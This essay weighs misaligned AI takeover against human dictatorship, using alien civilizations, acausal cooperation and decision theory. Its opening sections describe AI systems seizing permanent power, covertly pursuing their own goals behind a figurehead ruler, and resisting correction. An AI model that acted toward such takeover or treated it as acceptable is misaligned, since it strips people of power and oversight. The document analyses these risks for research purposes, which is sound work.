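# How alien civilizations and acausal cooperation affect the comparison of AI takeover with human rule

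## The two outcomes and the ways other civilizations bear on them

Advanced AI could lead to a permanent seizure of power, either by the AI systems themselves or by a person or small group using AI systems that obey them. Researchers have begun to ask which would be worse, partly because the answer affects where to direct prevention efforts. Almost all of that discussion assumes that only Earth is inhabited. If other civilizations exist, whoever wins on Earth might take resources those civilizations would have used, meet them, or even cooperate with some that are too far away ever to contact. Any of these possibilities could change how the two outcomes compare.

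### AI takeover and human rule

In a *misaligned AI takeover*, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain effectively all power and keep it. Human extinction may follow but need not. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper on how to improve the long-term future, describes a superintelligent AI that permanently disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, yet conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas.

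In *human rule*, one person or a small group uses AI that obeys them to gain lasting and effectively total power. The same paper imagines a dictator who at first can secure only ten years in power, uses that time to find ways to stay for another twenty, and within those twenty years obtains artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The AGI then allows a reign that would otherwise have ended to continue indefinitely.

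Most people lose their power in both cases. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group that seizes power with AI disempowers all other humans. The two cases differ in whose goals the AI systems serve. If a tyrant leaves every daily decision to loyal AI systems, that still counts as human rule. It is an AI takeover if the systems quietly pursue their own goals, which makes the tyrant a figurehead.

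Either AI or human rule could last a very long time. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload old versions to check that their goals have not drifted, so an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, whether humans or AIs wrote it. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that a settled star system may be easy to defend even against an attacker with far more resources. If so, the first division of space might be permanent.

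### Comparing them in an empty universe

The comparison here uses a *cosmopolitan perspective*, in which outcomes are judged by their value to all beings anywhere, not only to humans or to Earth. Some goals are still better than others. A galaxy full of flourishing minds counts for more than a galaxy of machinery that nobody enjoys, whoever built either one. But human lives get no extra weight for being human, and what happens on one planet matters little compared with what happens across billions of galaxies. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive would instead ask which winner is more likely to kill them.

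Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* shows how the two outcomes are usually compared. Davidson first compares the character of humans and AIs. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward AI models for being helpful and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. But whoever seizes power, human or AI, is likely to be worse than average. An AI takeover suggests that the attempt to align the AI failed, which Davidson reads mainly as a failure to make it accept correction and only as moderate evidence that its other values are bad. A human takeover selects for people who are self-obsessed and ruthless, some of whom are also vengeful or sadistic.

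Davidson leans towards AI takeover as the less bad outcome, but has a serious worry about it. Future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks with automated scoring, which could instil drives such as thrift with resources and steady progress. An AI with those drives might use the future for something mostly worthless by human standards. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, however, recalled frequent discussion of the question at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and said that various people had concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation.

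Both camps argue about how well each winner would use the resources it gets. Davidson's essay touches on aliens only indirectly, in a remark that an AI would be more competent than a human at things like threats and trade without contact, unless the human followed AI advice.

There are respectable reasons for leaving alien civilizations out. One is convenience. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, mostly works out what a civilization could achieve in an "otherwise lifeless universe" because that gives clean upper limits. Another is that there may be no aliens within reach. In a 2023 exchange with fellow philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Ord thought it more likely that humanity is alone in the region it can affect, and added that nobody knows how best to model several civilizations interacting. A third, philosophical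 reason is that if value simply adds up across space, aliens whom nobody from Earth can influence contribute the same amount whether AI or humans end up in control, so their contribution cancels out of the comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it absurd to think that the value of alien civilizations is relevant to what it is best to do today.

The cancelling argument works only for aliens whom the winner leaves untouched, not for those it displaces or meets. Ord's belief is also a judgment of probability, and he called the alternative quite plausible. In the same exchange, MacAskill suggested that one could reasonably put at 90% the chance that aliens would settle the star systems humanity would otherwise settle. On that estimate, a takeover mostly changes who uses the stars and only occasionally changes whether anyone uses them.

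### How far a winner could reach

How many aliens a winner could displace or meet depends on how far it could travel. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal sent today will never reach sufficiently distant galaxies. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

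According to Ord, light leaving Earth today can only ever reach places that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Measured in today's distances, this is the difference between the 62.9 billion light years that light from the Big Bang can eventually cover and the 46.4 billion it has covered so far. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, under 5% of those now observable, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

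The *reachable universe* is the region that probes leaving Earth could ever reach, given the expansion of space. Probes travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach almost everything that light leaving Earth now could reach. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, probes travelling at a steady 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Delay makes much less difference. Each year of waiting shrinks the reachable volume by one part in five billion, so waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the galaxies. A ruler who waited ten thousand years before launching any probes would lose almost nothing, provided that no rival was on the way.

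Rivals could come from well outside the sphere. Ord calculates that a civilization starting out now within 33 billion light years of us, twice the sphere's radius, could affect some of what Earth's descendants can affect. One that started earlier could come from farther away. Where two expanding civilizations meet, a boundary forms and each gets less than it would have alone. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models these boundaries and finds that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding civilization would imply some limit on the observer's own future expansion.

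All these distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Recent data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) favour dark energy that changes over time. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits one such model and finds a 93.8% probability, given the chosen data and prior assumptions, that expansion eventually stops and the universe collapses. However, the model's best fit falls in the other 6.2%, where the universe doesn't collapse, and the probability doesn't indicate when contraction would start. If dark energy does change in some such way, the 16.5 billion figure needs recalculating. Ord also considers a universe that keeps expanding but no longer accelerates. A civilization could then travel without limit and, if the universe were large enough, would eventually meet others on all sides, however rare they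 were.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Whether civilizations beyond all contact can matter depends on what makes a choice rational, which is disputed. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would lead it to expect the best outcome, taking into account what the act reveals about similar agents' choices.

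The two differ in a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of you, one that shares your memories and habits of thought up to a few minutes ago. You and the copy sit in separate rooms, and each of you either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

A follower of CDT reasons that their choice doesn't change what the copy does in the other room. If the copy cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating yields 3*q* on average and defecting yields 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, which is 1 + *q* more for any *q*.

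A follower of EDT asks what each choice would indicate about the copy. Let *p* be the probability that the copy chooses as you do. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and defecting has one of *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better whenever *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the copy matches you 99% of the time, cooperating yields 2.97 on average and defecting yields 1.04.

Defenders of EDT point out that two copies who follow EDT get 3 each, while two who follow CDT get 1 each. Defenders of CDT answer that this shows only the benefit of having a cooperative twin, and that your cooperating does not cause your twin to cooperate. They think EDT's mistake is to treat good news as if it were a good effect. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

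Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, explain that on non-causal theories such as evidential decision theory (EDT), your decisions in a relevant sense influence what similar agents do, even if those agents never observe you. In a large enough universe, some of them may live on planets that light from Earth will never reach. Followers of EDT have to take these agents into account, while followers of causal decision theory (CDT) can treat them as irrelevant. The choice of theory also affects how crowded a universe one should plan for. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* argues that anyone who gives EDT some credence, and thinks that exact copies elsewhere choose alike, may have to put significant weight on the possibility that other civilizations would claim most of the resources anyway.

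### Four routes

The simplest way aliens affect the comparison is *crowding out*. If the winner, human or AI, expands, it takes matter and energy that another civilization would otherwise have used. Whether this is a loss depends on which of them would have used those resources better.

A winner may also meet aliens, either as equals at a boundary or as the stronger party on a young civilization's home world. Its *treatment of those it meets* could range from generous trade to extermination. Finnveden argues in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* that such encounters would go worse if a misaligned AI were spiteful or refused on principle to compromise. Finnveden distinguishes the civilizations an AI might meet from those it never meets but can infer exist.

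Cooperation with those inferred civilizations could take two forms. In *acausal trade*, parties who cannot communicate each do something the other wants, based on a prediction of the other's policy. In *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), an agent helps other value systems because doing so is evidence that similar distant agents will help its own. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a discussion of common confusions about ECL, says the two can be told apart because you usually want to verify the other party's cooperation in acausal trade but not in ECL. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on whether advanced civilizations might share norms, adds that ECL rests on similarity between agents and recommends cooperation only in proportion to it, so a winner on Earth that thinks like nobody else would have no ECL-based reason to cooperate.

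ECL could also change how people today should rank the outcomes. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden suggests it may give humans a reason to care about benefits to distant civilizations whose values they do not share, and perhaps even about the values of a misaligned AI.

### Keeping accounts

To hold these effects together it helps to have one formula. None of the works named here uses it; it is only a bookkeeping device. For a winner X,

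V(X) = e·u + (1 − e)·s·a + M + T

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | probability that X expands through the reachable universe |
| u | value X produces per unit of resources |
| s | recovered share: the fraction of the resources open to an Earth-born civilization that others would take if it never expanded |
| a | value aliens produce per unit of resources |
| M | net effect of X on aliens it meets |
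| T | net acausal effects, from acausal trade and from ECL |

One unit is all the resources available to an Earth-born civilization. Value is scaled so that a well-run human future is worth 1 and resources that do no one any good or harm are worth 0. If X expands, it gets the whole unit and produces value u, which is negative if X fills space with suffering. If X stays home, aliens take a share s of the resources and produce value a per unit. The value of what X does on Earth alone is negligible on this scale.

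The formula adds up value without a ceiling, but some philosophers think value has one. This dispute matters less if aliens are common. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that anything Earth does is then a small change to a very large total, and a curve that flattens towards a ceiling is nearly straight over a small change.

Subtracting one winner from the other, with A for the AI and H for the human ruler, gives

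V(A) − V(H) = (e_A·u_A − e_H·u_H) − (e_A − e_H)·s·a + (M_A − M_H) + (T_A − T_H)

If there are no other civilizations, only the first bracket remains. The terms involving aliens are all differences between the two winners, so a consideration about aliens affects the comparison only if it applies differently to each winner. It reverses the ranking only if that difference favors the lower-ranked winner by more than the existing gap.

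Much of the existing work on aliens and the long-term future compares human survival with extinction, so its conclusions may not apply here. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* argues that preventing extinction gains much less than people suppose if aliens would take most of the resources anyway and use them about as well. But an extinction that leaves no successor on Earth has e = 0, whereas an AI and a dictator might both have e close to 1, in which case s·a drops out of the comparison between them.

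Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with u = 0.1 is certain to expand, a ruler with u = 0.3 has only a 20% chance of expanding, and M and T are zero. In an empty universe, the AI scores 0.10 and the ruler scores 0.06. If there are aliens, with s·a = 0.2, the AI still scores 0.10, but the ruler scores 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.22. The ruler moves ahead only because it may leave room for the aliens. If the ruler were also certain to expand, it would score 0.3 and the AI 0.1, with or without aliens.

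## How much other civilizations would take anyway

The recovered share *s* is 0 if nobody else could ever use what an Earth-born civilization leaves, and 1 if neighbors would eventually take all of it. No one has detected an alien civilization, so every estimate of *s* comes from a model of how often civilizations arise and how fast they spread. According to one well-known paper, civilizations already fill almost half the universe, but according to another, we could easily be alone. Using both papers requires a rule for how much weight to give each, and the choice of rule can move *s* from under 1% to over 60% even with the astronomy held fixed.

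### The expanding-civilizations model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models expanding civilizations, which it calls "grabby". Such a civilization spreads in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and keeps them unless another civilization displaces it. No civilization like ours can arise inside its territory. The model is the same whether biological beings or machines are in charge. It has only three unknowns: how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time, how often civilizations arise overall, and how fast they expand.

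The first unknown depends on *hard steps*, an idea the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Before dead matter becomes a civilization, it may have to pass through several stages that would each usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. *Robin Hanson's grabby aliens model explained part 1* suggests the first self-replicating molecules and the change from simple to complex cells as examples. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that has twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to complete them.

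Earth's history gives a rough value for *n*. On the few planets that complete all *n* hard steps within a window of length *T*, each step takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, regardless of its difficulty, and the average time left after the last step is the same. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life, giving *n* = 3.9. Life first appeared about 0.4 billion years into the window, which gives *n* = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value and consider values from 3 to 12 plausible.

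Given these numbers, humanity seems to have arrived surprisingly early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, the power law makes advanced life much more likely to arise there, so most civilizations should appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

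Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by a deadline. If expanding civilizations will soon fill space, no civilization can arise late and still find the universe empty. Our date is then fairly ordinary among civilizations that see no others. The usual alternative explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars are poorly suited to life, because flares hit them or one side stays permanently dark. Hanson and colleagues reply that this rules out those planets only if advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. It might instead arise on ocean worlds, for example, where most of these problems matter little.

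To estimate how often civilizations arise, the paper assumes that our date is typical of the dates at which expanding civilizations begin. It estimates how fast they expand from the fact that astronomers have found none. According to the model, such civilizations now control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and any that we could see would usually look much larger than the full moon. If the model is right, we probably see none because they expand so fast. A frontier that moves at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the first light from it, so observers have little time to see it coming, and most places from which it would be visible are already behind it. The absence of visible civilizations is strong evidence against speeds below about a third of the speed of light, and the paper concludes that the true speed is over half the speed of light.

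On these estimates, each expanding civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet another in 200 million to 2 billion years. When the simulations end, no empty space remains. That would make *s* equal to 1, since neighbors would eventually take whatever Earth left. But the simulations simplify the expansion of space and leave out the event horizon that will cut distant galaxies off from one another, so some regions of the real universe might stay out of everyone's reach.

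The argument from our early arrival is also open to dispute. Tristan Cook's 2022 paper *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* objects that Hanson and colleagues treat humanity as typical of two different groups. They treat us as typical of observers on planets that last about as long as Earth when they use Earth's remaining time to estimate *n*, but compare us with all civilizations on all planets when they call us early. Within the first group, we are not especially early, because star formation is tailing off and all civilizations on such planets will appear within the next 50 billion years or so. When Cook used the second group instead, he was about 85% confident that humanity's descendants would never encounter an expanding civilization.

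Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook's starting assumptions had largely determined the result. Cook's three priors for *n* had medians of 0, 1 and 3. The prior for the longest time any planet stays habitable had a median of about 10 billion years, although half of all planets last longer than 5,000 billion. Cook also tried much longer lifetimes, but Hanson pointed out that this version put 60% of its probability on universes with less than one expanding civilization per observable universe, too few to create a deadline. Cook conceded that the prior for *n* had been naive but stood by the charge about the two groups. Hanson accepts that few hard steps or short-lived habitable planets could also explain our date. Our early arrival is therefore some evidence for a crowded universe, but only for people who already think that hard steps are numerous and that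 small stars can host life.

### The chance that we are alone

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where life could arise and the absence of any sign of it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this conflict comes from treating guesses as known values.

Suppose the chance of a civilization arising around a given star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has a 21% chance of being empty, because a few low draws are enough to make the whole product tiny.

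The real factors are far more uncertain than that. Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, so Sandberg and colleagues model the rate with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

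The absence of any sign of other civilizations raises both figures, and how much depends on what one thinks it rules out. Finding nothing around a thousand nearby stars raises the 38% only to 39%. If civilizations tend to spread permanently through their galaxies, the fact that none has spread to our part of the Milky Way raises it to 85%.

The probability that *s* is 0 could be lower than 85%, because the calculation counts civilizations that exist at a given time, and resources that Earth leaves unused could also go to civilizations that have yet to arise. It could also be higher, because the reachable universe is only a small part of the observable one, so other civilizations could exist in the observable universe without competing for anything we can reach.

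Civilizations could be rare within each galaxy and still be numerous across the reachable universe. Schreiber (2025), in *Alien civilizations may be far rarer than hoped study suggests*, reports an estimate by Manuel Scherf and Helmut Lammer of the Austrian Academy of Sciences that the nearest technological civilization could be about 33,000 light years away. It would need to have survived for at least 280,000 years to exist at the same time as us. Even one such civilization in every large galaxy would mean an immense number within the reachable universe. But probes travelling at half the speed of light would cover 33,000 light years in 66,000 years, so if civilizations were that common and even a small fraction of them expanded, some should have arrived by now. Hanson and colleagues estimate that we can expect even one other civilization to be active in our galaxy today only if fewer than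 one in ten million goes on to expand. The number of civilizations that expand therefore matters much more for *s* than the number that exist.

### Marginal saturation

The published estimates of *s* are based on *marginal saturation*, the fraction of an Earth-born civilization's resources that would go unused if that civilization never existed. Marginal saturation equals 1 − *s* and, despite its name, is highest when the universe is otherwise empty.

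If only ten galaxies lay within Earth's reach and no other civilization existed, an Earth-born civilization would take all ten, which would otherwise stay empty. Marginal saturation would be 10/10 and *s* would be 0. With expanding neighbors, the Earth-born civilization might be first to only four of the ten. If the neighbors would eventually reach three of those four without it, and the last would stay empty, marginal saturation would be 1/4 and *s* would be 3/4. The six galaxies that go to the neighbors in any case don't enter the calculation.

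Suppose you think these two universes equally likely. More depends on Earth in the empty universe, where its civilization takes ten galaxies instead of four. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who cares about the total value produced will therefore weight each universe by its probability times the resources at stake. The empty universe gets a weight of 5 and the crowded one a weight of 2. The weighted average of 0 and 3/4 makes *s* 21%, compared with 37.5% for a simple average.

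A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts what any exact copies of themselves on distant planets will do. The more common life is, the more copies there are. If the crowded universe has 100 times as many copies who also see no aliens, its weight rises from 2 to 200, and *s* rises to 73%.

| | Empty universe | Crowded universe | Combined *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies each Earth takes | 10 | 4 | |
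| *s* in that universe | 0 | 3/4 | |
| Weight, ignoring copies | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1.5/7 = 21% |
| Weight, counting copies | 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 100 × 4 = 200 | 150/205 = 73% |

*Decision relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* describes such weights as wagers over possible worlds. A follower of EDT can make this wager without believing that the universe is crowded, as long as they believe that more depends on their decision if it is.

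Counting copies of us generally favors hypotheses on which civilizations are about as common as they can be without making our empty sky a surprise. Finnveden illustrated this in 2019 with three hypotheses about how common civilizations are among the roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe. If a civilization arises once per 10¹⁰ stars, there should be about a trillion of them, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us, so the empty sky rules that hypothesis out. If one arises per 10²⁰ stars, there should be about 100, and it is not so surprising that none has reached us. If one arises per 10³⁰ stars, we are almost certainly alone. The second hypothesis implies 10¹⁰ times as many copies of us as the third. Someone who thought these two hypotheses equally probable but weighted each by its number of copies would therefore act as if the second were nearly certain.

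A follower of CDT can reach the same conclusion by accepting the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). Under this assumption, you should reason as though you were drawn at random from all possible observers, so a universe becomes more probable in proportion to the number of people in your situation it contains. The extra factor of 100 in the table would then come from the probability instead of from the choice. So CDT favors the empty universe only for people who reject SIA, and philosophers disagree about SIA too.

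The weights also assume that value adds up without limit. An average utilitarian, who cares about average rather than total well-being, has less influence in a crowded universe, where one civilization is a small part of the whole. With Cook's middle set of assumptions, a total utilitarian who counts copies gives about 0.2% of the weight to our being alone in the observable universe, while an average utilitarian gives it 89%. Cook adds that large gains from trade with neighbors could bring average utilitarians back towards planning for a crowded universe, and a high enough chance of destructive war could push total utilitarians the other way.

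### The 64% and 84% estimates

Finnveden's 2019 estimate of *s* is based on a simulation. The key unknown is *f*, the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce a civilization able and willing to travel between galaxies. Finnveden took a prior for *f* from Sandberg and colleagues but made it more pessimistic, so that life typically begins on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰. This ensured that if the results still favored a crowded universe, the prior could not be the reason.

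Finnveden then accounted for the fact that we see no alien civilizations. He assumed that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and that a civilization takes about 4.55 billion years to develop, as ours did. Under these assumptions, about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets are near enough and old enough for their civilizations to have reached us by now. Seeing none practically rules out any *f* (the fraction of planets that produce such a civilization) above 10⁻¹⁵, but barely changes the relative probabilities of values below 10⁻²⁰. Weighting by the number of copies of us then pushes *f* back up, to a median of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. At that value, we should expect about 0.7 civilizations to have reached us, so the chance of seeing none is roughly one in two.

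Finnveden then simulated a sphere 40 billion light years in radius, from the Big Bang until about 60 billion years after it, and compared when aliens and probes from Earth would reach each region. At the median *f*, Earth's probes are first to only 0.5% of the space they can reach, and other civilizations would eventually take nearly all of that if the probes didn't. Earth's probes are first to much more at lower values of *f*. Averaged over all values of *f*, an Earth-born civilization gets about 5% of its reachable universe. Without that civilization, 36% of this share would stay empty forever and the other 64% (*s*) would go to other civilizations.

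Changing the assumptions changes the result surprisingly little. If probes can keep regaining their speed, making them ten times faster means that civilizations from a thousand times the volume could have reached us. The fact that we see none then implies that civilizations are a thousand times rarer. But each can also spread through a thousand times the volume, so the two changes cancel. The timing of life matters more. If habitable planets formed early and civilizations developed quickly, *s* falls to 49%, and if both happened late, it rises to 81%. Finnveden had little confidence in the exact value of *f*, but found it much easier to believe that *s* lies between 30% and 95%. Finnveden was still unsure whether travel between galaxies is possible, and whether life might have become common quite suddenly in recent cosmic history.

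The higher figure comes from Maxime Riché, in the 2025 series of posts that *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* introduces. Riché took it from Cook's simulations, which include hard steps and vary eight parameters, including the expansion speed and the fraction of civilizations that expand. With the same weighting by copies and resources, marginal saturation is about 16%, so *s* is about 84%. Part of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from the hard steps, which make civilizations more common as time passes. We could therefore have many neighbors later even though we have seen none so far.

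| Weight given to each universe | *s* in Finnveden's model | *s* in Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × own resources | below 1% | below 50% |
| Probability × own resources × exact copies | 64% | 84% |

The upper row is for someone who follows CDT and rejects SIA. Riché gives only upper limits there, and the limit for Finnveden's model is so low because its deliberately pessimistic prior puts nearly all the probability on empty universes. The 84% is only approximate, because Riché measured areas in pixels on a published graph instead of rerunning Cook's simulations. Reading the same graph by eye gave about 82%.

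Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should mostly use the lower row. If EDT is correct, each choice counts once for every copy, and a vast universe contains so many copies that even a modest credence in EDT dominates the calculation. Riché admits that the argument is not fully rigorous. It assumes that the stakes under EDT and CDT can be measured on a common scale, and anyone who instead gives each theory a fixed share of influence will end up between the two rows. Greater uncertainty about how common civilizations are also raises *s* for those who count copies, because a wider prior puts some probability on fairly crowded universes, which get more weight because they contain more copies.

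### Successors on Earth and the cost of delay

If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and take what we left behind. MacAskill, in the exchange with Ord that *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes, thought one could reasonably put the chance of this at 90%. Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and Riché points out that if a successor did evolve, the only loss would be the delay. Ord estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by one part in five billion per year, so a successor that set out 100 million years from now could reach only about 2% less than we can. This possibility would raise *s* even if there were no aliens, and it counts just as much under CDT.

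In the hard-steps model, a hard step by definition usually takes much longer than the time Earth has left, so a successor is likely only if the steps it would have to repeat are easy. That is more plausible after a disaster that spares other clever mammals than after one that leaves only microbes.

A successor species also needs a vacant planet. Neither a dictator nor an AI that held Earth forever without expanding would be likely to let a new species rise and settle the stars. Re-evolution therefore matters to a comparison between takeovers mainly if the regime later collapses and leaves no one in charge.

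Resources can also run down before aliens arrive to use them. Riché guesses that neighboring civilizations might arrive anywhere from 0 to 40 billion years after an Earth-born civilization would have. Stars like the Sun burn for about 10 billion years, somewhat smaller ones for about 100 billion, and red dwarfs for hundreds of billions or even trillions. A long wait would waste a good part of the usable energy if most of it is in stars, but little if advanced civilizations can use loose gas, dark matter or dark energy. Riché gives these two possibilities about even odds and, after allowing some chance of a successor from Earth, arrives at an average loss of 6%, which lowers the 84% to 79%. Riché calls these guesses speculative, but the loss would have to be many times larger to matter much compared with the choice of weighting.

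### Quiet aliens

All these estimates rely on our not having detected any alien civilizations. *Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding 2024) describes aliens that expand widely without revealing themselves. One objection is that a single defiant faction in any civilization could break the silence. But a civilization able to settle galaxies may also be very good at controlling its own members.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers expansion by machines that leave only faint traces. If most expansion is like this, the lack of a visible frontier is weak evidence that nothing is expanding. Existing searches are best at ruling out conspicuous civilizations. One survey of 100,000 galaxies, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, found none whose inhabitants were using more than 85% of the starlight.

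If the quiet aliens are far away, *s* hardly changes. Finnveden's 64% already assumes that we would notice aliens only when their probes arrived. Assuming instead that we could see them from afar makes no noticeable difference if they travel at 80% of the speed of light, and lowers *s* to 56% if they travel at only 50%. Hanson and colleagues' model also still works if alien regions look only subtly different, provided that we would notice being inside one, but we could then no longer infer from the empty sky how fast aliens expand. Astronomers might then find the edges of alien regions as long, faint arcs across the sky.

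Both simulations assume that no aliens have reached our neighborhood yet. If quiet aliens already control it, an Earth-born civilization would get only what they let it have, and they would keep whatever it left alone. That would put *s* close to 1 under both CDT and EDT.

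## How much value alien civilizations would create

If neighboring alien civilizations would take most of the resources an Earth-born civilization left unclaimed, then crowding them out loses the value they would have created with those resources. In the bookkeeping formula, *a* is this value per unit of resources, with a well-run human future set at 1. Nobody has data on alien civilizations, so any estimate of *a* depends on which parts of human history one expects to repeat elsewhere. Guesses range from nearly human level to about a hundredth of it.

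### The argument from mediocrity

Maxime Riché, who arrived at the 84% figure for *s*, starts from the *principle of mediocrity*, which says we should assume humanity is typical of civilizations unless we have information that sets it apart. *alien counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, likewise assumes that human values are the average among expanding civilizations, though it adds that someone might be able to deduce a difference.

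Much of Riché's argument rests on how little anyone can predict. Suppose we learned that humans are kinder than most species that reach space. To conclude that the human future will be better, we would also need to know how ancestors' kindness affects what their descendants do with galaxies billions of years later. If that link is weak or unknown, the *expected* value of the human future stays close to that of other species' futures, though any two actual civilizations could still turn out very differently.

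The rest of the argument is about selection. Riché looks only at the people who determine what an expanding civilization becomes. On Earth, they might be the ten or ten thousand people with the most influence over advanced AI. To reach that position, they and their ancestors have to win a series of contests, each of which narrows the range of possible winners.

The first contest is between kinds of biochemistry. Estimates of how fast a given chemistry produces civilizations vary by dozens of orders of magnitude, so the fastest is probably far ahead of the second fastest, and its civilizations will fill space before the others get started. Riché expects carbon-based life in water to win, because its ingredients are common and carbon bonds are stable but not too stable. The next contest is between planets. A small planet loses its atmosphere and its inner heat, and without that heat it also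 loses the moving plates that recycle nutrients and steady the climate. A very large planet may keep so much atmosphere that little light reaches the ground, and its gravity limits the size of animals.

Then species compete. The first one able to build a technological civilization spreads everywhere and leaves no room for a second. Riché expects it to be social, land-dwelling and meat-eating, with a large brain and an unusual ability to learn from others. Within that species, regions with good farmland, energy and trade routes pull ahead, followed by states that value science and economic freedom. The companies that first sell digital products on a large scale can then afford the computing power that advanced AI needs. The last to compete are the individuals who shape the AI, whom Riché expects to be very intelligent and either technically gifted or eager for influence.

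Other pressures could also make the winners' values similar. Natural selection favors animals that find food pleasant and injury painful. Helping relatives, returning favors and protecting one's reputation are advantageous in many environments, and any large society must deal with free riders and with agents who cheat the people they work for. Civilizations that handle these problems badly may also destroy themselves in wars or ruin their climate before they reach other stars, but Riché thinks such disasters filter civilizations much less than the contests do.

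From all this, Riché guesses that other expanding civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity's. Riché's 50% interval is 90% to 105%, and the 80% interval is 25% to 200%. For calculations, Riché uses 90%, the lower end of the 50% interval.

Riché's essay on the contests covers only the supporting arguments and openly leaves out those against. Some of the supporting arguments are also weaker than they look. The description of the winning states and companies closely fits the present-day United States, which is unsurprising because Earth is the only case anyone can study. The contests also mostly reward ability, which gives reason to expect that alien AI developers would be clever and ambitious, but clever and ambitious people can want entirely different things. The evolution of cooperation comes closer to being a reason to expect shared values, although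 a species can cooperate well among its own members and care nothing for anyone else.

### Values as accidents of history

The opposing case is that human values depend on details of our past that other species will not share. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the EA Forum, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen gave one reason to think evolution might not repeat itself. He finds it reasonably plausible that evolution does not tend to produce technological cultures that build on themselves over generations, as the human one does. If humans died out, similar traits would then be very unlikely to appear in another lineage. This supports the view that humans are unusual among animals, but Riché compares humans with other *civilizations*. If technology requires a rare set of traits, the few species that achieve it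 might share those traits with us.

Whether aliens would create as much value as humans depends partly on whether there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent species can discover, as it can discover mathematics. If there are, aliens are about as likely as humans to find them. If not, we can only judge futures by our own values, which humans are more likely than aliens to share. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who take roughly the second view. They argue that what we would want after careful reflection depends partly on human culture and the human brain, and that we should therefore prefer future agents to descend from humans, since those agents will have powerful tools for shaping the world to their liking.

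A commenter in an earlier EA Forum discussion pointed out that even a 20% chance that our values are peculiar to humans is enough to favor a human future, other things being equal, but the advantage this implies is small. If aliens have an 80% chance of doing as well as humans and a 20% chance of producing nothing of value, they produce 80% as much on average. On the same assumptions, *a* falls to a tenth of the human level only if the chance that our values are peculiar to humans is 90%.

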